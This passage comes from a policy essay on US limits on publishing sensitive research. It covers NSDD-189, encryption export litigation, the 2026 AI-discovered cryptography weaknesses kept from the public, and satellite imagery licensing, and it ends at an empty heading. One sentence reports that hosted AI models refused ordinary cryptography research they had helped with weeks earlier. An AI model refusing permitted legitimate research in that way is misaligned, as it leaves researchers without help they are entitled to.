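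The surveys suggest several reasons. Contracting officers write the restrictions from standard clauses and may never have heard of a 1985 directive. COGR and AAU asked for a government-wide training programme for these officers, and complained of "home-grown" terms that individual defence offices had invented. A bigger problem was that much of the money reached universities through companies. In the first survey, 77 of the 138 clauses came from defence contractors passing on the terms of their own contracts, and 19 came directly from the Defense Department. Orders to Pentagon staff did not bind these companies. They had often agreed to secrecy for good commercial or military reasons, and had no reason to remove the clause for a university subcontractor doing basic work.

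The directive also has no means of enforcement. Researchers cannot use it to appeal a restriction, and it sets no penalty for officials who violate it. The Corson panel had wanted agencies to count the restrictions they impose, but the directive does not require this, so universities had to do the counting themselves, twice in four years.

The restatements also differed from the original rule. In 1985 the only exception was for statutes, but the memoranda of 2008 and 2010 added exceptions for regulations and executive orders. Congress has to pass a statute, while the executive branch can issue regulations and executive orders by itself, so the memoranda instructing officials to obey the directive also gave the executive more room to depart from it.

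In November 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which replaced "sensitive but unclassified" and dozens of similar labels with one system called controlled unclassified information. Each category has to rest on a law, regulation or government-wide policy, which is an improvement on labels that any office could invent. But the system also gave a permanent legal footing to a tier between open and secret, which NSDD-189 had not provided for. The Pentagon reconciled the two in a 2016 version of the 7000 clause. Fundamental research is exempt from approval before publication if the contracting officer has found in writing that the project is fundamental and involves no controlled defence information.

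### Research security and the rule in 2026

Since about 2018 the government has worried more about whom American scientists work with than about what they publish. Officials fear that China in particular uses recruitment programmes and undisclosed funding to obtain research early or to steer it. In response, the White House (2021) issued a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, with disclosure rules for researchers who take federal money. It cited NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research and did not limit publication. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes these research-security rules, which apply to relationships and behaviour, from classification and export controls, which apply to information.

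The distinction is harder to maintain under the current rules of the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Its guide for judging proposals (Department of War, 2026) still defines fundamental research by reference to NSDD-189, but forbids the department to fund such research in collaboration with any organisation on 13 lists of foreign entities. The department says the law requires this ban for one of the lists, and its own memoranda impose it for the rest. Those memoranda are hard to reconcile with the directive, which protects the conduct of research as well as its reporting and makes an exception only for statutes. The department could reply that it is choosing whom to fund and leaving scientists free to do the work with other money.

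Published papers also serve as evidence under these rules. Co-authorship alone is not enough to reject a proposal, but if a scientist has published with someone from a listed institution in the past five years, the project needs measures to reduce the risk. A careful researcher may therefore decide not to co-author such a paper.

Pressure increased in 2026. In January the department announced further spot checks of awards and work on automated vetting, in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. In August it ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, to examine their links with certain institutions in China, Russia and Iran or risk losing federal money, as Combs and Ruthven (2026) reported in *Pentagon orders security review of 30 universities*. By October universities were cutting such ties, according to Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign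 research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. Nobody has a good measure of how much these research security measures harm science or improve security. A Defense Department official acknowledged this at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), and called the need to understand the effects urgent.

NSDD-189 has outlasted all these changes. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2025 that its principles "largely govern" federal research policy. It cited a 2024 study in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged those principles still valid even though commercial technology now matters more to the military and campus research is closer to the market. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) praises an open research environment, but its passage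 on research security builds on NSPM-33 and does not name NSDD-189.

### Nothing between open and secret

The best argument for the 1985 rule is that it makes research hard to withhold. An official has to classify the work, preferably before it begins, and the university may then refuse to do it. The people bound by the decision also know about it and can object or leave. The 7000 clause gave officials an easier way to restrict publication, and they used it widely, without a stated test, on work that nobody had judged dangerous enough to classify.

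The main objection is that some results are too risky to publish in full but unsuitable for classification, as some influenza papers later proved to be. The Congressional Research Service (2004) had already observed that the most concerning publications fell outside the areas that classification and export control traditionally covered, and that nobody knew whether those tools would work as well there. In a critique of current research-security policy, FAS argues for a clearer way to identify national security information and for matching protective measures to each project's risk.

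Defenders of the directive can cite the surveys as some evidence that any middle category will grow, but the surveys covered only a bad one. The Corson panel's version required a project to meet all four of its criteria, and it included a 60-day limit, no official veto and a duty to count how often the category was used. The government never adopted this version as a general rule for funded research. Its absence may even have encouraged the improvised clauses, since a contracting officer with a real worry had no approved option short of classification.

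## Encryption code and code-breaking results since 1991

The 1985 directive did not change the export statutes, and in the 1990s the government used them to regulate encryption software as a weapon. The State Department's Munitions List, which set out the arms that needed an export licence, included it alongside tanks and missiles. The department consulted NSA before deciding on a licence application. Companies could usually export products with 40-bit keys, but these gave little protection. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one in eight days by trying possible keys on a network of workstations.

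The same rules exempted information in the "public domain", such as anything on sale in bookshops or available in libraries. The department applied this exemption to technical writing but not to encryption software, so the same code could be exempt on paper but controlled on a disk.

### The book and the disk

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with RSA. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and in 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a book. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

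In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a disk containing the code from the book. In May the department ruled that the disk was a munition because it held each program in a separate file, ready to compile (turn into a form that a computer can run), which made it more useful to anyone building an encryption product.

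Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey, in Washington, ruled for the government. The arms export statute barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the list. On the constitutional claim, Richey assumed that the code was speech but held that the government was controlling the disk for what it could do, not for the ideas in it, so the government had to meet only a lenient test. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and never ruled on the merits.

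The department's reasoning was weak because the book was a ready substitute for the disk. A foreign intelligence service that owned the book could type in or scan the code, so controlling the disk added only a few days of clerical work. In 1997 volunteers in Europe did this on a much larger scale. They scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of PGP's source code, which had left the United States legally as books, and released a working version. The department probably treated the book and the disk differently for legal reasons. Requiring a licence for books would have been an obvious prior restraint, and the Justice Department had warned in 1978 that even the existing rules went too far.

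### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him in 1992 that he needed a licence to publish the program abroad, and in 1993 it appeared to extend this requirement to the paper. After he sued in 1995, the department said that only the program needed a licence.

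Bernstein argued that source code is speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint. The government answered that code is a working part of a machine. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel sided with Bernstein in three rulings in 1996 and 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, compared source code to the equations that mathematicians use to express ideas precisely. The dissenting judge thought that people mostly use encryption code to encrypt things, and that occasional use in teaching did not make it expression.

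The two sides agreed that code both expresses ideas and does things, but they disagreed about which property should determine the legal test. If the rule is aimed at what code does, a court asks roughly whether the restriction is reasonable given the government's interest. If the rule makes people seek permission to speak, the licensing scheme must contain safeguards, no matter how serious the danger is.

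Fletcher took those safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A government that requires permission before speech must meet three conditions:

1. It may hold up the speech only for a short, fixed period before a court considers the matter.
2. The speaker must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove that the ban is justified.

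The encryption rules failed all three parts of the *Freedman* test. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but no limit applied once they referred it to the President. An applicant could appeal within the agency, which had no firm deadline, but could not get a court to review the result. The government did not have to go to court. Officials could also refuse any application they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. The sixty-day limit in Adleman's 1980 grant met part of the test, but officials did not have to prove anything to a judge.

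The ruling never became settled precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the court returned the case to Patel. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, but Patel dismissed the suit in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce them against his work.

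Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which by then ran the controls, told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code but needed a licence for most of the programs in electronic form. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, holding that encryption code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. This decision still stands, but it is narrower than the one Bernstein briefly won. The court said code's function matters when a judge weighs a restriction, and it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

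A later case suggests how a court might treat code it considers dangerous. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for 3D-printed guns. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the order while the company sued. It reasoned that a wrongful ban would harm the company temporarily, whereas nobody could take the files back once they were online. Judge Warren had reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

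### How the controls ended

The government dismantled the encryption controls in stages, and at first it gave up very little.

| Date | What became easier | What stayed under control |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | The Commerce Department took over non-military encryption, and allowed 56-bit exports for two years by companies that promised to build in "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain keys | Stronger products, and source code on disks or online |
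| December 1998 | 56-bit products, after one review and without key recovery; stronger ones for banks and some other users | Most other strong products, and source code on disks or online |
| January 2000 | Retail products of any strength, after one review; public source code, with no review | Knowing exports to embargoed countries, and some products for governments |
| January 2011 | Public programs in compiled form, if their source code was already public | Public source code still required a notice to the government |
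| March 2021 | Most public source code, with no notice | Notice for code that uses non-standard cryptography |

President Clinton's order of November 1996, which transferred control to Commerce, was partly meant to protect the controls in court. It declared that the government controlled encryption software for its function, not the information in it, which was the point disputed in the lawsuits. Export law normally lets companies argue that a control is useless because foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere. The order ruled out this argument for encryption, on the grounds that exports could do harm even where foreign equivalents existed and that a court could not examine the question without exposing classified information. Officials therefore no longer had to consider s in the inequality given earlier.

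A January 2000 rule ended the requirement to get government permission before posting public encryption source code. Instead, anyone posting such code had to email the web address or a copy of the code to the Commerce Department and the NSA by the time of posting. They did not have to wait for a reply, so the government kept a record of what was public but could no longer delay publication.

These changes brought the rules for published encryption software close to those for other published material. Commerce's export rules do not apply to technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on an unrestricted website. Encryption software had previously been excluded from this exemption. The exemption depends on whether anyone can obtain the material, regardless of how dangerous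 it is. An author can therefore usually remove unclassified work from these controls by publishing it. The controls are strongest against work that a company does not publish but shares selectively with foreigners.

Four pressures contributed to different parts of the change. Litigation best explains why the government freed public source code. It announced the new policy four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit, and the policy freed what Bernstein and Junger wanted to post. But the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to source code, so the lawsuits cannot explain why the government also freed compiled commercial products.

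Foreign competition explains more of that. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. American software companies told Congress that they were losing sales to them while foreign buyers got strong encryption anyway. Industry pressure worked largely because these products made that argument credible. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls, so the administration had reason to act before Congress did.

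The National Research Council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, had a slower effect. Congress had requested it, and 13 of the 16 committee members accepted security clearances and heard the government's classified case, whereas the 1980 study group had taken NSA's concerns on faith. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm, and that people could debate the policy adequately without classified information. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually, starting by making 56-bit products easy to export. At first the administration allowed this only for companies that promised key recovery, but it dropped that condition two years later. The report probably made it more respectable to relax the controls, though it did not force the administration to do so.

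### The lattice results of November 2026

The old controls were meant to stop foreigners from obtaining strong ciphers. By late 2026, officials worried more about AI systems that could find ways to break those ciphers.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its models had found. Lattice ciphers rely on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and they underlie several new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic had shared the work on November 16 with several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The company also showed the results to the US government before publication, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

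The main result is a faster quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices, whose grids have extra algebraic regularity. The panel found that the attack does not threaten the standards as currently used. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, far more than any physical computer could perform, would fall well short of breaking the smallest versions. The attack's advantage grows with n, one dimension of the structure, but the standards fix n at 256 and reach higher security by adding more components. The panel expected others to improve the attack, but could not say whether improvements would make it practical. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them.

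The panel published its assessment on the same day as the results. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they could, and combine ciphers based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how hard the companies had tried to break them. A failed attack is evidence that a cipher is sound, and a rule that releases only successful attacks would withhold that evidence.

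NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, said on December 3 it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic itself decided to publish the papers, after a two-week outside review. Neither the panel nor Matishak and Martin mention any official request to change or delay them.

### The discoveries that stayed unpublished

The government and the companies handled other discoveries very differently. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), officials had been talking with the leading AI companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with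 enough computing power.

The public first heard about this on December 2, when NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected ciphers. NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. Eight technology companies endorsed faster migration the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

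At a briefing on December 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre corrected a common assumption that the warning referred to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid, and concerned other algorithms. The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

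Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. They said they had then worked with officials in "close consultation on what to disclose and when", and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

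So the government heard first, its British ally heard through secret channels, and most outside cryptographers learned only that something had happened. The companies and officials decided together what to release. The public statements do not establish whether the companies could have published despite an official objection.

### A pause with no published legal basis

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, described a more forceful role for NSA. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules under which staff doing sensitive work would need security clearances, NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and the companies would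 limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). VandeHei had also reported a request from the administration, but could not tell whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement confirms the secrecy and the new safeguards on models, but does not mention a pause. The evidence best fits an informal request, although Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called it a directive and noted that NSA's legal authority to impose restrictions was unclear.

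The government's formal powers cover this case poorly. The general classification system would not ordinarily cover a private company's own discovery, and secrecy orders apply only to patent applications. Export controls can restrict unpublished code-breaking technology, especially when a company shares it with foreign staff, and the Commerce Department had used them against two of Anthropic's models that June. But they exclude published material, so they would normally stop applying to a paper once it appeared. A court might still block publication of a particular result, as Judge Warren did in 1979, if the government sued and showed that publication would cause grave harm.

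A compulsory "first look" would probably face the *Freedman* test if it delayed publication. No public version of the proposal sets a deadline, puts the burden of proof on NSA or provides for court review. The voluntary review of the 1980s formally gave more protection, since authors could ignore NSA's advice. The companies have so far cooperated in 2026, so nobody has tested the arrangement in court. Reuters quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

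The limits on customers raise a problem that the older cases did not. An academic who uses a hosted AI model for research depends on what its developer allows the model to do. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay of December 8, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reported that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. The academic can still publish after such a refusal, but may be unable to do the research. The First Amendment allows a company to limit its own product, but it restricts officials who coerce a company into suppressing speech they dislike, as the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. An academic would have to prove that coercion, and a private request leaves little evidence.

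### Whether to withhold a break in a working cipher

There is a good case for some secrecy. In 1982 NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past voluntary review, and a paper describing a practical attack on a widely used cipher would fit that description. Adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, and replacing a cipher across the internet takes years. Officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. Withholding the method while telling everyone to switch ciphers gives defenders some of the benefit of disclosure without showing attackers how to break the old one.

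The value of secrecy depends largely on how long others would take to find the same thing. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third developer with similar models could as well. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If s, the chance that an adversary gets the equivalent anyway, rose from 0.1 to 0.9 over a year, the harm averted by secrecy would fall to a ninth of its starting value. These values are illustrative, but they show why a short delay is easier to justify than a long one.

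A pause in research is harder to defend than a delay in publication, because it also stops the companies from learning which ciphers are weak. Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans and their government more exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

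The secrecy also caused problems, and it was incomplete. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST had named no affected algorithms and that cryptographers who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the ciphers flagged in NSA's guidance that the hidden result might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The guidance showed adversaries where to look if he was right, and may have led some organisations to replace the wrong systems first if he was wrong. Soghoian also feared a rushed migration that would take important systems offline.

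Nobody has said publicly when the secrecy should end. A natural time would be when the vulnerable ciphers are out of use, but that date varies greatly between organizations. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035.

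## Licences for commercial satellite images since 1992

By 1999, foreign products had made US limits on encryption exports hard to defend. Limits on commercial satellite images became hard to defend for the same reason, so in 2020 the US government made the availability of substitutes the main test in its licensing rule.

### The bargain of 1992 and 1994

No private company operated an imaging satellite when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992. The government kept the detailed pictures from its spy satellites secret and sold coarser ones from its civilian Landsat satellites. Companies saw a market for sharper images among farmers, mapmakers, oil firms and news organisations.

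The Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Land Remote Sensing Policy* (2023), lets such companies operate if they hold a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the licensing. A licensee must operate "in such manner as to preserve the national security of the United States" and must offer every government the images of its own territory. If a licensee breaks the terms, the Secretary can fine it up to $10,000 a day and ask a court to shut the system down.

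President Clinton set out detailed licence terms in a directive of March 1994, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (White House, 1994). The government would look favourably on applications for satellites whose images were similar to those already on the world market, or soon to be. A licensed company had to use government-approved encryption and keep a year's record of what it had instructed its satellite to photograph. If the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State found that national security or foreign policy might be harmed, the Secretary of Commerce could, after consulting them, order the company to limit collection or sales. The industry calls this power shutter control.

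A memo to Clinton gave the reasons for the bargain. The Commerce Department expected a market of $5 billion to $15 billion by the end of the decade, and other countries were already building satellites. The memo also recorded a disagreement over whether Commerce could still issue a licence, or let a company use one, after Defense or State had set conditions. The directive did not settle this, but a late addition allowed appeals to the President.

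Companies disliked how vague the power was. When NOAA issued new regulations in 2000, industry sources told Satellite Today (2000) that the rules contained no standard for deciding when a threat existed.

### Who can order a satellite to stop

The current procedure comes from a 2017 agreement between the departments, which is an appendix to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). Officials issue a limited-operations directive in four steps:

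1. The Secretary of Defense decides that national security requires a limit, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State can do the same for foreign policy or international obligations. Neither may delegate the decision.
2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce first, unless the matter is too urgent.
3. The Secretary sends Commerce a determination that sets out the conditions and describes the interest at risk.
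4. Commerce immediately notifies the companies.

The conditions should cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary. Officials must also consider milder measures than a ban, such as delaying the images or reducing their quality.

If the Secretary of Commerce thinks the conditions are wrong, Commerce imposes them while objecting. The President's national security adviser then looks for a compromise or takes the dispute to the President, and officials try to settle it within seven working days. Disputes over new licences move more slowly, through three committees of increasingly senior officials, then the Secretaries and finally the President. The draft licence before each committee must contain whatever conditions Defense or State has found necessary.

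This procedure puts responsibility on very senior officials, but it gives companies little protection. It sets no maximum length for a directive and does not require the government to go to court. The agreement creates no legal rights. Companies can appeal a listed set of licensing decisions, but directives are not on the list, and no appeal can challenge a military or foreign policy judgement. A court applying the *Freedman* test would look for these missing safeguards, although the government could argue that the company accepted the condition when it took the licence.

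### Fixed limits and the Israel rule

Officials also wrote permanent limits into licences. Companies with early licences for half-metre images had to wait 24 hours before releasing each image. According to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the explanation published with the current rule, the departments negotiated such conditions among themselves without public comment. An applicant could wait 120 days or more for a licence and only then learn its conditions. US companies with radar satellites, for example, could not take images sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold 0.24-metre images.

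Congress itself set one limit in the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996, which allows agencies to license satellite images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. NOAA took this to mean sources outside the United States and set the limit at 2 metres from 1998. At that resolution, each pixel covers a square of ground 2 metres across, so a car fills about two pixels.

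The limit was supposed to change with what was available on the market, which required someone to check. Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, complained in *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* that NOAA made no formal review until 2017. That review left the limit at 2 metres.

NOAA checked the market again in 2020, using a method described in *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020). Staff contacted 16 satellite operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. Any one of the five would be enough for a buyer who wanted such images. Analysts then measured 12 sample images, the sharpest of which had a resolution of 0.4 metres. Brothers also pointed out a gap in the law. Companies that only resell images need no licence, so an American reseller could sell sharp images of Israel from foreign satellites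 while an American satellite operator could not sell its own.

In July 2020 the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) changed the limit to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area. An Israeli defence official warned that terrorists could use the sharper images to locate military and civilian sites, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). Under the amendment, however, the limit depended only on whether such images were already available, not on how much harm they could do, and foreign companies were already selling them.

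### The 2020 tiers

The rest of the licensing system changed in the same month. In 2019 the Commerce Department had proposed using fixed technical criteria to divide satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. Companies objected that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk, and that the criteria would soon be out of date. Foreign competition had grown quickly. In 2006 there were 25 US licences and about 29 foreign systems, and by 2020 other countries had launched or planned over 250 more.

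Commerce therefore adopted a test that several companies and its own advisory committee had suggested. Officials sort each satellite into one of three tiers according to who else offers substantially the same images. The licence counts below are from late 2021, as reported by the defence news site Breaking Defense.

| Tier | Who else offers equivalent images | Main conditions | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
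| 1 | A source that Commerce does not license, usually a foreign one | Basic conditions, including the Israel limit | 61 |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | The same, plus obeying limited-operations directives and getting the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite | 6 |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions | No count given |

Suppose that a US company builds the first satellite to take shortwave-infrared images, which use light just beyond what people can see, with 10-metre pixels. It would move through the tiers as follows:

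1. Nobody else offers such images, so the satellite starts in Tier 3. The Defense Department asks for a ban on selling them, and Commerce imposes it for a year while the military works out how to protect itself.
2. The ban expires and the company begins selling. The images are now available, but only from a US licensee, so the satellite moves to Tier 2. The company can sell freely unless it receives a directive.
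3. A foreign company starts selling equivalent images. Commerce moves the satellite to Tier 1, and the US company no longer has to obey directives.
4. The foreign company goes out of business. The satellite stays in Tier 1, because changes in the market can only move a satellite to a less restrictive tier.

NOAA used a satellite like this to explain the last two steps. For Tier 1, it reasoned that a US restriction cannot prevent harm if buyers can get the same images elsewhere. This amounts to treating s as close to 1 in the inequality given earlier.

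That is a sensible starting point but only approximately true. Officials ask whether an ordinary customer could substitute one product for the other, which is easier to judge than whether the two are equally useful to an enemy. Unlike the Corson panel's criteria, the rule does not distinguish between allied and hostile suppliers. A single equivalent satellite in an allied country is enough to put an American one in Tier 1, even if that ally would stop its own company's sales in a crisis. Officials do consider foreign restrictions already in force when they compare the products.

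The rule also puts the burden on the government to justify refusing a licence. Commerce presumes that an applicant will obey the law, and it cannot refuse a licence on the grounds that a satellite is too capable. It has 60 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the applicant can demand an answer, and Commerce must then grant the licence within three days unless both sides agree to more time or Commerce has specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break the rules. The government cannot add conditions later unless the company asks to change its licence or breaks the rules.

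### Temporary conditions in practice

Temporary conditions are the most flexible part of the system. They last up to a year from the time the government can first evaluate the satellite's images, and Commerce can extend them twice. They can run beyond three years only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally requests it. Commerce must consider whether the risk is "specific and compelling", whether the condition would work, and whether something less restrictive would be enough. But it has to accept the other departments' findings on these points as final, which weakens its review. If it still disagrees, it can take the dispute to the committees.

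In late 2021, Breaking Defense obtained a set of these conditions for groups of satellites that could photograph the same place more often than foreign competitors could. Frequent images can reveal troop movements or changes in activity at a secret site. The conditions protected a confidential list of places, numbering 60 to 70 according to industry sources. To photograph one of them more often than foreign competitors could, a company had to notify NOAA 48 hours ahead. It could then take images for at most 25 minutes in each of up to three one-hour periods every 48 hours, or 75 minutes in total.

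One company official called the conditions "a big step backwards". Another complained that NOAA had no deadline for answering the 48-hour notices, so a company might miss the event it wanted to photograph. A third industry source said that such a case might once have stalled in the bureaucracy for over a year, whereas companies could now at least plan around known terms. But the source still expected American companies to end up in second place, because foreign firms were advancing faster than the government could loosen its limits.

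NOAA removed many of the temporary conditions in August 2023. An executive at Umbra, a US radar satellite company, told the space news site Payload that no resolution limits remained except over Israel. This roughly followed the rule, under which most conditions were supposed to end within three years.

### Germany's check on each order

Germany's Satellite Data Security Act, in force since December 2007, regulates individual sales. A company that sells data from a high-grade satellite must run a sensitivity check on every order, using criteria that the government has set by regulation. The check considers:

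- how much detail the data contain
- which area they show
- how soon after collection the customer would receive them
- where the satellite would send them
- who is asking for them

If the combination is sensitive under the regulation, the company needs a permit for that order from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. Otherwise, it may deliver the data without approval.

The German check can therefore separate cases that the American system treats alike. A month-old image of a naval base may be harmless when an hour-old one is not, and the check can treat a university differently from a foreign army. A US directive could also limit how quickly companies release images, but it is an emergency measure, and Tier 1 companies do not have to obey it. But under the German system, the company has to check every order, in peacetime as well as in war. The check also depends on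 what customers reveal about themselves and on how good its criteria are, because officials never see an order that the criteria fail to flag.

### Rules or case-by-case judgement

Before 2020, US officials could tailor each licence to a particular satellite, but companies faced long waits and conditions they could not predict. NOAA suspected that some operators had set up abroad as a result. The fixed criteria proposed in 2019 would have been predictable, but officials would have had to rewrite them whenever the technology changed. The tiers are a reasonable compromise because they apply a fixed test whose result changes with the market. They still depend on officials noticing what foreign companies sell, which can take a long time, as the Israel limit shows.

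The government lost flexibility that it might want most in a sudden war. Of the 67 licences in the first two tiers in late 2021, 61 did not require the company to obey a directive. The government would have no standing power to give orders under those licences, even if the foreign substitutes turned out to be slow or unreliable.

The US government does not seem to have used shutter control where it had that power. Defense One's *US says it won't tell space-imagery companies to stop showing Gaza photos* (November 2023) reported that it had "never yet been used". Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense the same in 2021 and gave two reasons: nobody knew how much the government might owe the companies, and news organisations would probably have sued under the First Amendment and might have won.

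No public evidence of a formal order has appeared since. When the satellite company Planet withheld images of the Middle East in April 2026, Kruczek (2026) stressed in *When Washington Closes the Shutter* that the government had requested this, not ordered it. Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, likewise described such restrictions as government requests. The procedure does not require officials to announce an order, so a secret one is possible, but every affected company would know about it. In the known cases, the government bought the images or asked companies to withhold them.

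## Satellite images withheld in wartime, 2001 to 2026

In wartime the US government has kept commercial satellite images out of circulation by buying them, suspending an ally's accounts, and asking companies not to sell them. It did not use its formal power over licensed satellites in any of these cases, and the people who lost access to the images had very little they could challenge.

### Buying every picture of Afghanistan

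The United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, 2001. At the time, Ikonos, owned by the Colorado company Space Imaging, was the only commercial satellite producing images that showed objects about a metre across. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made maps and analysed pictures for the military, bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of Afghanistan. It paid $1.91 million for the first 30 days, renewed the deal for a second month and let it lapse in early December.

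The government had sharper pictures from its own spy satellites, but unclassified images were easier to share with allies. Duncan Campbell reported in the *Guardian* that the Pentagon made the deal after reports of heavy civilian casualties near Jalalabad, and backdated it to the start of the bombing. Reporters Without Borders and other press advocates objected that news organisations could no longer independently check what the bombs had hit.

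John Pike, who ran the research site GlobalSecurity.org, told the *Guardian* that news organisations might well have sued over a formal order as a prior restraint. Because the government bought the images instead, they had no order to challenge. Space Imaging was a willing seller, the government may buy images like any other customer, and a newspaper has no general right to make a company sell to it. A lawyer could have argued that buying pictures to suppress them is a form of censorship, but no court ruled on the point.

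The purchase had some merits as a restriction. The company was paid, the contract had an end date, and the public soon learned of the deal. But it worked because one company sold nearly all the sharp images. To do the same in 2026, the government would have had to buy out many companies in several countries, including China.

### Suspending Ukraine's accounts

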